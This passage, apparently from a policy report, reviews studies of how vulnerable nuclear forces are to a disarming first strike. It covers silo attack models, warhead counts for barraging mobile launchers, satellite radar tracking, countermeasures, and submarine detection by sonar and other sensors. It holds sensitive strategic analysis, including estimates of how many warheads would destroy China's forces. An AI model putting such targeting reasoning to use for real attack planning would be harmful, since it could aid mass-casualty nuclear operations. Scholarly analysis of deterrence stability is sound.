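American crews can also now reassign a failed missile's target to another missile within minutes. Many submarine warheads have a new fuze that measures their height on the way down, calculates whether they will land long or short, and adjusts the height of the explosion to bring it closer to the silo. Lieber and Press estimate that this fuze roughly triples the number of American submarine warheads that are useful against hard targets.

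They applied the model to two imaginary sets of targets: 100 moderately hard shelters for mobile launchers and 200 silos.

| Attack | Shelters surviving, of 100 | Silos surviving, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 land-based missile, two warheads per target | 8 | 42 |
| Modern submarine missile, two large warheads per target, failed missiles replaced | 0 | 0 |
| Modern submarine missile, three large warheads per target, no replacements | 0 | 0 |
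| Modern submarine missile, two smaller warheads per target, new fuze | 0 | 1 |

The zeros are rounded averages. If each of three warheads has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, independently of the others, the silo survives one time in a thousand. Across 200 silos, there is still about an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives.

The formula also assumes that warheads scatter evenly around the silo. An error shared by all the missiles, such as a guidance fault that appears only on their wartime route, would move the whole pattern off target, and sending more warheads of the same type would not help much.

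More importantly, the model leaves out launch on warning, as Lieber and Press acknowledge. They present their results as evidence of a trend rather than a prediction of how a real attack would go, and that evidence is convincing. A country with missile silos now depends much more on launching its missiles before they are hit or on having too many silos to attack.

China has since built many more silos. Aiming two warheads at each of its 343 silos would take 686 warheads, nearly two-fifths of the 1,770 that the United States has deployed.

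Better accuracy could also make an attack less deadly to civilians. To destroy a silo with a large warhead, the attacker must explode it so low that it sucks up soil and spreads radioactive fallout. A very small warhead could explode high enough to avoid this, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Lieber and Press calculate that a 0.3-kiloton bomb would need a CEP of 10 to 15 metres, which they think the newest American guided bomb can probably achieve.

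"The New Era of Counterforce" used Defense Department software to compare two simulated attacks on five imaginary sites in North Korea. Ten 455-kiloton warheads killed millions of people across the peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs killed about as many as conventional operations might, provided the sites were outside cities. Pimpale expects such a reduction in deaths to weaken restraint. But aircraft must carry these small bombs to the target, so the comparison is weak evidence about a surprise attack on hundreds of silos deep inside Russia or China.

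### How far a launcher can get

A mobile launcher is much easier to destroy than a silo. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007), a study of China's DF-31 missile, gives a lethal radius of 2.875 kilometres for a 100-kiloton warhead against a launcher. The launcher is hard to target, however, because it has moved since anyone last saw it.

A mobile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres after half an hour, though roads and terrain would narrow this down. The area grows with the square of the time, from about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes to about 20,000 after two hours, so a photograph from the day before is almost useless for aiming.

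An attacker with enough warheads can try to destroy everything in the area. Covering 1,260 square kilometres would take about 76 of the warheads in Li's study, allowing for overlap. Nuclear weapons make this possible because their larger blasts allow for more error about where a target has gone. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, put the most powerful American conventional bomb at three to five tons of TNT and the smallest American nuclear weapon at about 300 tons.

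Li, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, assumed that the United States knew where every launcher was when it fired its missiles and that the launchers were already moving. Missiles from submarines 4,000 kilometres away would arrive in 14 minutes. Li then calculated how many 100-kiloton warheads it would take to cover either the whole area a launcher could reach by then or only the roads in it, at China's average road density.

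| Launcher's speed | Warheads per launcher, average roads | Warheads per launcher, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it can reach in a given time. Li considered 90 kilometres an hour technically challenging for a vehicle that weighs about 56 tonnes with its missile. Even at that speed, destroying 20 launchers on very dense roads would take 1,600 warheads, and the United States then had 1,632 of this type on its submarines. Li concluded that mobility alone could not protect a force of about 20 launchers if the United States could find them all.

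That conclusion depended on the size of the force. China now has about 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, and attacking each with eight warheads would take 1,056. Adding two for each silo brings the total to 1,742, almost every warhead the United States has deployed. Some of those are bomber weapons, which would take hours to arrive, and others are on submarines in port or out of range. The United States would also want to keep some to deter Russia.

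The total depends heavily on the assumptions, however. If the launchers were moving at 20 kilometres an hour, destroying them would require only 264 warheads. If they were still in their garrisons, a few dozen might be enough. The United States could also take more warheads out of storage, now that New START no longer limits how many it deploys. An attack on dispersed launchers would therefore require far more warheads than it did in 2007, because China's force is larger, but the larger force does much less to protect launchers still in garrison.

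Warning gives the crews some time to move, but perhaps not enough to fire. In one Chinese exercise that Li describes, crews took 27 minutes to prepare for a launch, nearly twice the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine.

For a long time, China relied on nuclear forces that might not survive a first strike. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was "far from assured". Wu infers that China set a very low standard for effective deterrence and was content if an attacker could not rule out retaliation. This supports Ludvik's point that a vulnerable force can still deter. All three cases predate China's new silo fields.

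More recent work generally casts doubt on whether the United States could limit the damage from a major opponent's retaliation. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of articles on new technology and nuclear forces, which together suggest that American prospects of doing so are "poor and declining".

### Finding launchers with radar

All these figures for launchers depend on the attacker knowing where the launchers were a few minutes earlier. Ordinary satellite cameras cannot reliably provide those locations, because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold for about 30 per cent of all hours over land. They checked a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a camera could have seen all four at once less than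 1 per cent of the time.

Radar works at night and through cloud, and it can search for vehicles in two ways. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a satellite's path into a detailed image, and it works best on stationary objects. Ground moving target indication (GMTI) filters out the stationary ground and detects moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency when a radar wave bounces off something moving towards or away from the satellite. A satellite system needs both to follow a launcher that alternates between driving and parking.

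Detecting moving vehicles by radar (GMTI) is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency of every echo far more than a truck's speed does. But Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite detected passenger cars moving at only 8 kilometres an hour.

Li examined a then-current plan for 21 American radar satellites, each orbiting at about 1,000 kilometres and able to detect a launcher up to 2,800 kilometres away. One satellite could cover a given place for about 13 minutes before the next took over. Li looked for ways a launcher crew could interrupt the tracking.

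The radar would often look at the road from a low angle, so anything tall beside the road could block its view. If a launcher drove three metres from a row of ten-metre buildings, the radar could not detect it until the satellite had risen 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the echo from the ground directly below was too strong for the radar to detect the launcher. That left about a quarter of the full range of angles at which detection was possible. Trees whose branches nearly met over the road gave almost complete cover.

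A launcher would also disappear from GMTI whenever it drove at right angles to the radar beam, because it would be moving neither towards the satellite nor away from it. On a straight road, the gap might last 36 to 100 seconds. The launcher would disappear again at almost every turn, and after a turn at a busy junction it might be impossible to identify which vehicle the radar had been following.

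The crew could also make the launcher harder for radar to detect by covering it with a box whose flat sides reflect the beam away from the satellite. Radar can detect a fainter object only at closer range, so each satellite would cover less ground. Li calculated that the United States would need 200 satellites instead of 21 if the box cut the launcher's echo to a fiftieth of its normal strength, and 2,139 if it cut the echo to a thousandth, the theoretical limit.

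Li concluded that neither the United States nor China could be confident, because the planned radar could not follow the launchers continuously, and China could not count on a few dozen of them surviving if they were found. Congress was already worried about the cost of such systems. Fetter and Sankaran report that in 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a 21-satellite system would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to build and another $33 billion to $49 billion to run for 20 years. Even under the most optimistic assumptions, the system could watch a given area for fairly fast vehicles only 40 to 67 per cent of the time.

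MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, extended the calculation from the satellites to the attack itself. According to a grant proposal that the Stanton Foundation (2021) published as an example, earlier work had no framework for how an attacker forms a belief about a launcher's position, or updates it as new sightings arrive and old ones age.

MacDonald reviewed the ways radar can work, listed the tasks involved in following a moving target, and designed several constellations of satellites. He then used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly varied conditions, to estimate how often each constellation would detect a launcher. Another model used those detections to calculate the area where the attacker would think the launcher might be. In simulated attacks on an equal opponent and on a weaker one, with forces based on real ones, MacDonald covered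 these areas with warheads, like tiles on a floor.

The linked models show how many satellites an attacker needs, because gaps in coverage enlarge the areas that a limited number of warheads must cover. MacDonald found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. Several countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat the system. The thesis therefore concludes that current or future radar satellites are unlikely to make mobile missiles much less survivable.

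### Hundreds of small satellites

The United States now has far more than 50 surveillance satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, announced with a launch in May 2026 that it had "hundreds of satellites now on orbit" and that its new constellation of many small satellites supports GMTI, among other missions. *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* (Machi, 2026) also reports the GMTI role. The NRO launched the constellation's first satellites only in 2024, according to *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

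Satellites that support GMTI may do much less than follow every launcher. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the satellites carry various payloads, including communications equipment, so only some may have radar. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that a Space Force general had expected the first "actual" GMTI satellites within a year. A spokesperson then corrected this, saying that the first dedicated ones would not fly until 2028 and that the earlier satellites "were built primarily for other missions". Everstine's *U.S. Space Force, NRO To Field Space-Based GMTI In 2027* had given an earlier target of 2027. GovExec (2025) reported that the planned number of satellites is classified.

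SpaceNews' *Pentagon budget affirms Space Force role tracking moving targets from orbit* lists mobile missile launchers among the intended targets, alongside tanks and trucks.

Launching the 50 satellites in MacDonald's estimate is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, since the United States has shown that it can launch several times as many in about two years. But tracking may not have become cheap. Fetter and Sankaran describe commercial radar satellites from the Finnish company ICEYE that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each. Because such a small satellite has a weak radar and a small antenna, it can search only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study. A hundred of them would search about as much ground as one large satellite and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The marginal cost of a large satellite in that study was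 about $1 billion, so the small ones may save very little.

A hundred satellites do have other advantages. They can look from many directions and return to the same place more often, and they would be harder to destroy. Military versions may also have much stronger radars than ICEYE's. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* announced a $4.16 billion award to SpaceX for satellites that track aircraft, which is harder than tracking ground vehicles. The award is a small fraction of a few hundred billion dollars, which suggests that prices have fallen, but it may not cover a complete system. MacDonald's price is probably too high now, though public figures do not show by how much.

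More satellites would also weaken some countermeasures, especially those Li based on a system of 21 satellites. A crew can't wait for a gap between satellites if gaps hardly ever occur. A launcher driving at right angles to one radar beam is not at right angles to another from a different direction. Buildings on one side of the road don't hide it from a satellite on the other side. Li wrote that the United States would have to multiply its satellites so that at least one was always well placed.

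Other countermeasures would work about as well against 500 satellites as against 21. A tunnel hides a launcher from all of them. Thick tree cover blocks a radar's view from low angles, and reflections from the ground blind a radar directly overhead. Some radars use longer wavelengths that pass through leaves, but they need larger antennas to produce an equally sharp image, which is a problem for a small satellite. A box that weakens the launcher's echo would be especially useful against small radars because they have less power. On a clear day, though, a camera could still photograph the box.

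Crews can also disguise a launcher. In the 1980s, according to Fetter and Sankaran, the Soviet Union had a programme to put a small intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked identical to an ordinary articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite images, an analyst could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. Other options are jamming and decoy radio transmitters. The decoys are simple and cheap enough to deploy hundreds for each real transmitter.

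MacDonald's judgement about countermeasures has therefore held up better than the estimate of numbers. The new satellites make it much more dangerous for a launcher to drive openly along an empty road, but they have much less effect on one that stays in a tunnel, moves under cover or travels among similar lorries.

Even if an attacker tracked a mobile launcher perfectly, the launcher could move while the attacker's missile was in flight. Fetter and Sankaran explain that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new target information in flight, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. The warheads also cannot manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. An attacker who knew exactly where a launcher was when the missile was fired would therefore still need several warheads to cover the places the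 launcher could reach. To overcome these limits, the United States would have to build and deploy new long-range missiles, which would take years.

### One vehicle among many

A GMTI radar shows a moving vehicle as a dot, with little to indicate what kind of vehicle it is. After each scan, tracking software has to identify which new dot is the launcher it was following. AI could help most here, because it could follow thousands of vehicles at once and combine radar with photographs, radio signals and records of how missile units usually travel.

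The difficulty of tracking a launcher depends on how often satellites observe it. Suppose there is one moving vehicle per square kilometre and the launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour. Ten minutes after the last observation, it could be any of about 140 vehicles, compared with only one or two after one minute. More satellites can observe it more often, which makes the software's task much easier. An NRO official quoted in Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Evolution Of U.S. Satellite Proliferation, NRO Official Says* said that the size of the GMTI constellation would depend on how often it needed to revisit its targets.

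When several vehicles could be the launcher, AI can eliminate some of them. It might rule out one that has turned onto a road too steep for a 56-tonne launcher, or one that is travelling without the usual escorts. If the vehicles stop, a SAR image can show their length, but this may not be enough to identify the launcher. Li estimated that a DF-31 launcher is 18 metres long, while the Chinese standard for ordinary articulated lorries allowed up to 16.

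Small errors add up when an attacker must follow a whole force. Suppose each launcher passes through 20 places a day where it could be confused with other vehicles, such as busy junctions, and the software picks the right vehicle 99.9 per cent of the time at each one. The software has a 98 per cent chance of still following any one launcher at the end of the day, but only about a 7 per cent chance of still following all 132. If AI raised the success rate to 99.99 per cent, the chance of following all of them would be about 77 per cent. This improvement could make a great difference to a disarming strike, even though it hardly matters for one launcher. The software could correct some of its mistakes later, for example by recognising a launcher when it returned to a known base.

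The defender can make launchers much harder to track than a busy junction does. Suppose each launcher enters a tunnel with nine similar lorries, and all ten leave at different times. With no radar coverage inside the tunnel, the software may be unable to tell them apart. It can follow all ten, but the attacker then has 1,320 possible targets. At eight warheads each, destroying them would take 10,560 warheads, nearly three times the American stockpile. AI could reduce this number only if the real launchers differed detectably from the other lorries, perhaps in their weight, their radio traffic or the way their crews drove. The defender would try to remove those differences too.

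An attacker could not easily test its software in advance because, as Fetter and Sankaran point out, a country may never practise with its full set of countermeasures in peacetime. The attacker might learn to see through them during a long conventional war, but it would probably not have time to do so in the days before a nuclear war.

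## Engineering studies of submarine detection

Radar cannot track a submerged submarine, so searchers rely on the few signals that pass through water or reach its surface. Outsiders understand the physics of these signals well enough to estimate how far away a sensor could detect a submarine, but their estimates vary widely because the noise levels of modern submarines are secret.

### Sound

A nuclear submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller all make noise. Passive sonar picks up this noise with underwater microphones, usually arranged in a long line called an array. It makes no sound, so the target cannot tell that anyone is listening. But it shows only the direction of a noise, so the searcher has to manoeuvre to work out the distance.

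Close to a submarine, sound spreads in all directions and its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so it is a hundredth as strong at ten kilometres as at one. Farther away it fades more slowly, because the surface and the seabed stop it from spreading up and down.

Submarines are much quieter when they move slowly. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports on a Chinese naval study of how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a major passage from China's coastal seas to the Pacific.

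| American sonar | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

The strait is about 250 kilometres wide. Covering it would take three seabed arrays with a range of 50 kilometres each, or 25 arrays with a range of 5 kilometres each.

The ranges vary so much partly because conditions at sea vary. Background noise in the deep part of the South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of Hainan, a small change in direction can make a sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker. Stefanick notes that such variations can matter more than decades of work on making submarines quieter. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that warming seas will change how sound travels underwater, and therefore how well submarines can hide.

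Quieter machinery has shortened the range of passive sonar so much that a British and a French SSBN collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Active sonar sends a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. But the sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back. If its intensity falls with the square of distance each way, the echo's intensity falls with the fourth power, and doubling the range takes 16 times the transmitted power. In the Yellow Sea, one type of active sonar has a range of only 3.5 to 5 kilometres. The submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives it time to leave.

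Navies can reduce this last problem by putting the transmitter and the receivers in different places. The submarine's crew then knows where the pulse came from but not where the silent receivers are. Such a network is easiest to build near a navy's own coast.

### Detections and false alarms

Any detector has to separate a weak signal from background noise. One set to react to very faint signals raises many false alarms, but making it less sensitive causes it to miss real submarines.

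Nuclear reactors emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through seawater and almost everything else. A submarine cannot shield them, but nearly all of them also pass through detectors without leaving a trace. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (Hallsjö, 2026) models a 20,000-tonne detector in the middle of the Strait of Gibraltar. A submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor passes at 18 knots, keeping as far from the detector as it can. Over six hours, the detector registers an average of 1.6 particles from the submarine and 0.1 from other sources.

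| Particles needed to raise an alarm | Chance of detecting the submarine | Chance of a false alarm in six hours | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 10% | 2.4 days |
| 2 | 51% | 0.6% | 45 days |
| 3 | 25% | 0.02% | 3.4 years |

The last column assumes that operators check one six-hour period after another. Changing the alarm rule can reduce false alarms only by increasing missed detections, and vice versa. To reduce both, the operators need a stronger signal or less noise.

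Sonar software has to judge whether a submarine is present thousands or millions of times an hour. If a network of sensors checked 30 million square kilometres of ocean every hour, one square kilometre at a time, and wrongly reported a submarine in one of every million empty squares, it would raise about 720 false alarms a day, compared with the 14 SSBNs in the entire US fleet.

False alarms also make tracking harder because, when there are enough of them, software can join them into convincing paths for submarines that do not exist. Stefanick cites research showing that tracking can fail above a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power. The threshold depends on the system, but AI cannot overcome it simply by processing the same data faster.

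### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about one kilometre. Because the distortion falls with the cube of distance, a magnetometer would have to be a thousand times as sensitive to detect the same hull at ten kilometres.

New quantum magnetometers, which measure the field through its effect on atoms, are far more sensitive. According to UK Defence Journal, they could in theory detect a hull tens of kilometres away. Extending the detection range from one kilometre to 30 would take a 27,000-fold improvement in sensitivity. *Quantifying the advantage of vector over scalar magnetic sensor networks* (2025) reports that the best of these instruments can already measure changes of tens of femtotesla, about a billionth of the Earth's field. But waves and other natural sources cause much larger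 changes, and a more sensitive instrument picks those up too. Decoys also become easier to make, because the signal they have to imitate is so faint.

*Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021), a survey, found that sonar still had a longer range than quantum sensors and predicted that these sensors would have little effect on SSBNs. However, it suggested that rows of magnetometers along a coast could make an area too risky for submarines to enter.

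A moving submarine also leaves a wake, which can slightly change the waves, currents and temperature at the surface. American and Soviet scientists have tried to detect these changes with synthetic aperture radar since the 1970s. In simulations by Chinese researchers that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection falls sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. An SSBN on patrol is usually both slow and deep. The method looks more useful against attack submarines that have to move quickly through shallow water.

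Lidar sends laser pulses into the sea and measures the light that comes back. Stefanick calculates that a satellite passing overhead would need a laser of about two kilowatts, firing about 2,000 pulses a second, to hit a submarine three times. That would cover only one narrow line of sea. Lidar also fails in thick cloud, and clouds cover between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

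The problem with antineutrino detectors is instead their size. Hallsjö treated the Strait of Gibraltar as 6 kilometres wide, less than half its real width at the surface. Covering the 800-kilometre gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain equally well would take about 133 detectors, with a total mass of 2.7 million tonnes. In Hallsjö's model, a submarine passing at 5 knots produces about a thirteenth of the signal it would at 18.

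Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026) reviewed most of these technologies and concluded that a threat to SSBNs was "highly unlikely" to emerge in the coming decades. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a 2025 talk at MIT on the same research, Sanchez explained that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that now limit detection, and that lidar and sensors in space would need advances far beyond what seems plausible.

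### The Australian forecast

A group led from the Australian National University reached a much more pessimistic conclusion for submarines. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) asked whether science would make the oceans transparent by the 2050s, when submarines that enter service in the 2030s will still be at sea. In a "first principles" analysis, they treated a submarine as a large metal object in fairly uniform water and considered every kind of trace it might leave, including chemical and biological ones, rather than studying particular sensors.

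Participants in a 2019 workshop identified ten factors, including batteries, underwater communications, new sensors and methods of hiding. They estimated how likely progress on one was to lead to progress on another. For example, they put the chance of good enough underwater drones at 75 per cent if batteries became good enough. Intelfuze, a program that combines uncertain opinions for intelligence analysts, was used to turn these estimates into an overall probability.

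| Assumptions | Probability that the oceans become transparent |
|---|---|
| All factors included | 80% |
| No advantage from geography | 71% |
| No progress in hiding submarines | 88% |
| Neither | 83% |

Progress in hiding submarines lowers the probability only from 88 to 80 per cent. During the Cold War, by contrast, Western navies made their submarines many times quieter. Bradbury and colleagues therefore warn that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable".

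The 80 per cent figure summarises expert opinion. The model contains no detection ranges or estimates of how many sensors an ocean would need. It also tends to produce a high figure, because nine of the ten factors can only make the oceans more transparent and the experts rated nearly all the links between them at 75 or 90 per cent.

The supporting evidence is also thin. It comes from 16 publications, and one 2015 study by Bryan Clark, a former American submariner, supports eight of the ten factors. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reported Clark's prediction that better sensors and computing would make submarines much easier to find. Another of the 16 publications is about finding sharks from traces of DNA in seawater, and Bradbury and colleagues took it as highly reliable evidence that new sensors were 90 per cent likely to detect the next generation of quiet submarines.

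Still, they considered that many weak sensors of different kinds might together find a submarine that none of them could find alone, especially if a decoy could fool only some of them. Studies of single sensors can miss this possibility.

### Defended home waters

Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects new technology to help submarines more than it helps the forces hunting them. Seabed sensors, drones and mines are easier to deploy and maintain near home than in an enemy's waters. Russia and China keep their SSBNs in bastions near their own coasts, so they can use these systems against American attack submarines that hunt for them there.

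Russia's bastions are in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. China's probably include parts of the South China and East China Seas, the Yellow Sea and the Bohai Gulf. Stefanick estimates that each country has about 3 million square kilometres in which to hide its submarines, and calculates how long a search would take.

In the example, five SSBNs patrol separate areas of 600,000 square kilometres, and two American attack submarines search each area at 10 kilometres an hour. The Americans know the boundaries of the areas. They always detect an SSBN that comes within 10 kilometres, they never have a false alarm, and nobody tries to stop them. If the SSBNs stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Because they move, an SSBN may slip into water that the Americans have already searched. The probability of finding it after *t* days is then

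P = 1 − e^(−t/63)

After 60 days, the chance of finding any given SSBN is about 61 per cent, but the chance of finding all five is only about 10 per cent. After 180 days, the chance of finding all five is 77 per cent. The search would also occupy ten attack submarines, a fifth of the American force.

The result depends on the detection range. At 5 kilometres, which is within the Chinese estimate for a towed array against a slow submarine, the 180 days would become about a year, and at 30 kilometres, two months. Real searchers would also face decoys and a defender hunting them. Russia is developing an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine, with an advertised range of about 1,400 kilometres.

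The longer an attack submarine searches, the more likely the defender is to find it. Suppose the attack submarine would take an average of 60 days to find the SSBN, and the defender's sensors would take an average of 20 days to find the attack submarine. In three cases out of four, the defender would find the attack submarine before it found the SSBN. With twice as many sensors, the defender would do so in about six cases out of seven. Even after an American submarine finds an SSBN, the SSBN's captain can lead it across a field of the defender's sensors, whether or not the crew knows it is being followed.

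The attacker can avoid this long search by following each SSBN from the moment it leaves port, as American submarines did with Soviet ones in the Cold War. Stefanick thinks this is the most plausible plan but doubts it would work as well today. The follower has to be quieter than its target and able to move faster without being detected, and the United States is "very unlikely" to regain the lead in quietness it had over the Soviet Union.

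The noise level of Chinese submarines is disputed. A 2009 chart from US naval intelligence showed China's current class as easier to detect than older Russian attack submarines, while Chinese writers have compared its noise level to that of an American attack submarine. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the boats were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun.

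Defending a bastion ties down ships, aircraft and attack submarines that a navy might need elsewhere. Bastions also put SSBNs in waters where a conventional war might be under way, so American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines could unintentionally threaten China's SSBNs.

### The open ocean

American SSBNs can use tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, roughly ten times the area of a Russian or Chinese bastion. With the same number of searchers, Stefanick's 180-day search would take about five years in this larger area. In that time every SSBN would have returned to port many times, and the searchers would have had to start again.

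Underwater drones could expand a search more cheaply. Stefanick cites a Chinese study in which a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour. That is about 12 days of travel, but an SSBN stays at sea for months, so several drones would have to follow it in turn, without advance information about its route. If a drone could call a replacement from up to 10 kilometres away, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

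China has since begun testing much larger drones. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes two designs about 40 metres long with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. At 10 kilometres an hour, a drone with that range could travel for 77 days, which would remove much of the need for a relay. But it would still have to find the SSBN, stay quiet enough to avoid detection, and follow the submarine using only the direction of its sound. Stefanick argues that a drone able to do all this would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

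### Leaving port

Every SSBN passes through a small, known area when it leaves its base, so an attacker can wait there with submarines, drones or mines instead of searching an ocean. But the defender also knows where to look and can fill the area with sensors. The United States escorts its SSBNs with armed vessels until they reach a safe place to dive. Stefanick assumes that Russia and China have effective procedures too, but acknowledges that the details are largely speculation.

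An attacker might also try to attach a tracking device to a submarine's hull. The defender could probably detect a signal strong enough for the attacker to receive, and underwater robots can inspect the hull before the boat sails.

The departure from port matters most for small fleets. Under Stefanick's assumptions, a 60-day search was six times as likely to find one particular SSBN as to find all five. Britain has only one boat on patrol. That boat is much harder to find than a Chinese boat in a bastion because it can disappear into the Atlantic once it is clear of the coast, but an attacker who followed it undetected from its base would have found Britain's whole force at sea.

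### What AI adds to sonar

Sanchez found that only one new technology, AI that processes passive sonar recordings, would improve the detection of SSBNs. Neural networks can learn to recognise the sounds of particular vessels, but the gains in published research were "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

Stefanick reports that these networks work best when engineers combine them with models of how sound travels in the ocean. They still perform worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. They also need recordings to learn from. A navy can collect far more of these in its own waters, where it knows which ships were present, than in an enemy's.

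If sound falls with the square of distance, software that can detect a signal half as strong extends detection range by 41 per cent and would shorten Stefanick's 180-day search to about 127 days. Software that needs only a tenth of the signal would triple the range and cut the search to about 57 days. That gain would be serious for submarines in a bastion, but searching an area ten times as large would still take more than a year and a half.

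Sanchez's finding applies only to unclassified work. Navies have secret archives of submarine recordings, and an AI system trained on them could perform better than the published systems. It still could not recover a sound that background noise had completely covered.

### China's "Transparent Ocean"

China has its own programme for finding submarines, called "Transparent Ocean". Horowitz describes five layers: listening arrays and observatories on the seabed, buoys that relay their data, ships and aircraft, satellites, and an AI system that combines all the data. Chinese military writers call the AI system the "Deep Blue Brain". According to Bradbury and colleagues, a laboratory in Qingdao leads the work and hopes to use lidar from satellites to locate submarines as deep as 500 metres.

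In 2010 China completed a fibre-optic listening system on the seabed, connected to the shore, and in 2017 its state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. According to Horowitz, the more ambitious parts of the programme are still at the research and prototype stage, although Horowitz warns that there is little public information about it. Horowitz thinks a transparent ocean is unlikely even with AI, because communicating underwater is difficult.

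Chinese researchers have reported testing a quantum magnetometer that hangs from a drone. Even a sensor with a range of one kilometre could be useful if enough drones carried it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would search 200 square kilometres an hour, so 100 drones could cover a 3-million-square-kilometre bastion in about six days. This assumes that the submarines are near the surface and that wrecks and ships cause no false alarms. The drones would also have to fly low and slowly for days, which is practical only for the side that controls the air, probably China in its home waters.

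The Guardian described many recent claims about submarine detection as speculative and noted that most came from China. Published successes are also a poor guide to what China can do, since it would probably keep its best methods secret.

Horowitz considers the programme a clear threat over time to American underwater superiority, especially in narrow areas such as the Taiwan Strait. The threat is mainly to attack submarines, because American SSBNs do not need to enter those areas. The network could strengthen China's second strike, by making it harder for American attack submarines to hunt Chinese SSBNs, without doing much to weaken America's.

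### Where the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about dates. Bradbury and colleagues' forecast is for the 2050s, while Stefanick is most confident about the 20 years to 2045. A submarine that enters service in the early 2030s could be safe for the first half of its career and vulnerable in the second. But dates do not explain all of the disagreement, since Stefanick expects SSBNs to remain reliable for 20 years "and beyond" and Sanchez's "coming decades" could easily include the 2050s.

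The studies also set different standards. Bradbury and colleagues call an ocean transparent if sensors can detect large objects in it. Stefanick asks whether an enemy could find, identify and keep tracking enough submarines to prevent retaliation, even while the defender used jamming and decoys. An ocean could be transparent by Bradbury and colleagues' definition and still hide enough submarines for a second strike.

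The studies disagree about whether submarines can stay hidden as detection improves. Bradbury and colleagues expect progress in many sciences to overwhelm any countermeasure, while Stefanick expects the defender to use the same progress to protect its submarines. The studies also disagree about geography. Bradbury and colleagues forecast that narrow passages will matter less as the whole ocean becomes transparent, but Hallsjö's and Stefanick's figures show sensors working far better in narrow or nearby waters than across an ocean.

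Stefanick and Sanchez have the stronger case for the next two decades because they explain why particular sensors fall short. Their case is weaker for the 2050s, when an attacker might use a kind of sensor that nobody has thought of yet.

Rapid progress in AI could bring that date forward. If AI did decades of sensor research in a few years, forecasts based on the usual pace of science would put the date too late. But a submarine's magnetic field would still weaken with the cube of distance. An ocean-wide sensor network would also still take time to build, and the country whose submarines it was meant to find would be able to see it being built.

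## Tracking and attack in practice, from the Cold War to Iran

States have hunted for one another's hidden weapons several times, and the results can be used to check the calculations. The evidence is strongest for conventional missile launchers, because the attackers fired at them and investigators could later look for wrecks. American submarines followed Soviet ones without attacking them, so nobody knows how an attack would have gone.

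### Following Soviet submarines

Long and Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces was far better than most experts believed. Most RAND analysts had already underestimated it in the 1950s, when they assumed that the Soviet Union was too large and closed for anyone to find its air bases. American intelligence had debriefed more than 300,000 people returning from the country, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and the Air Force used their reports to choose targets. Spy planes and satellites later supplied photographs. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew how much the Air Force had learned, concluded in 1960 that Soviet bombers took six to eight hours to load and were "sitting ducks".

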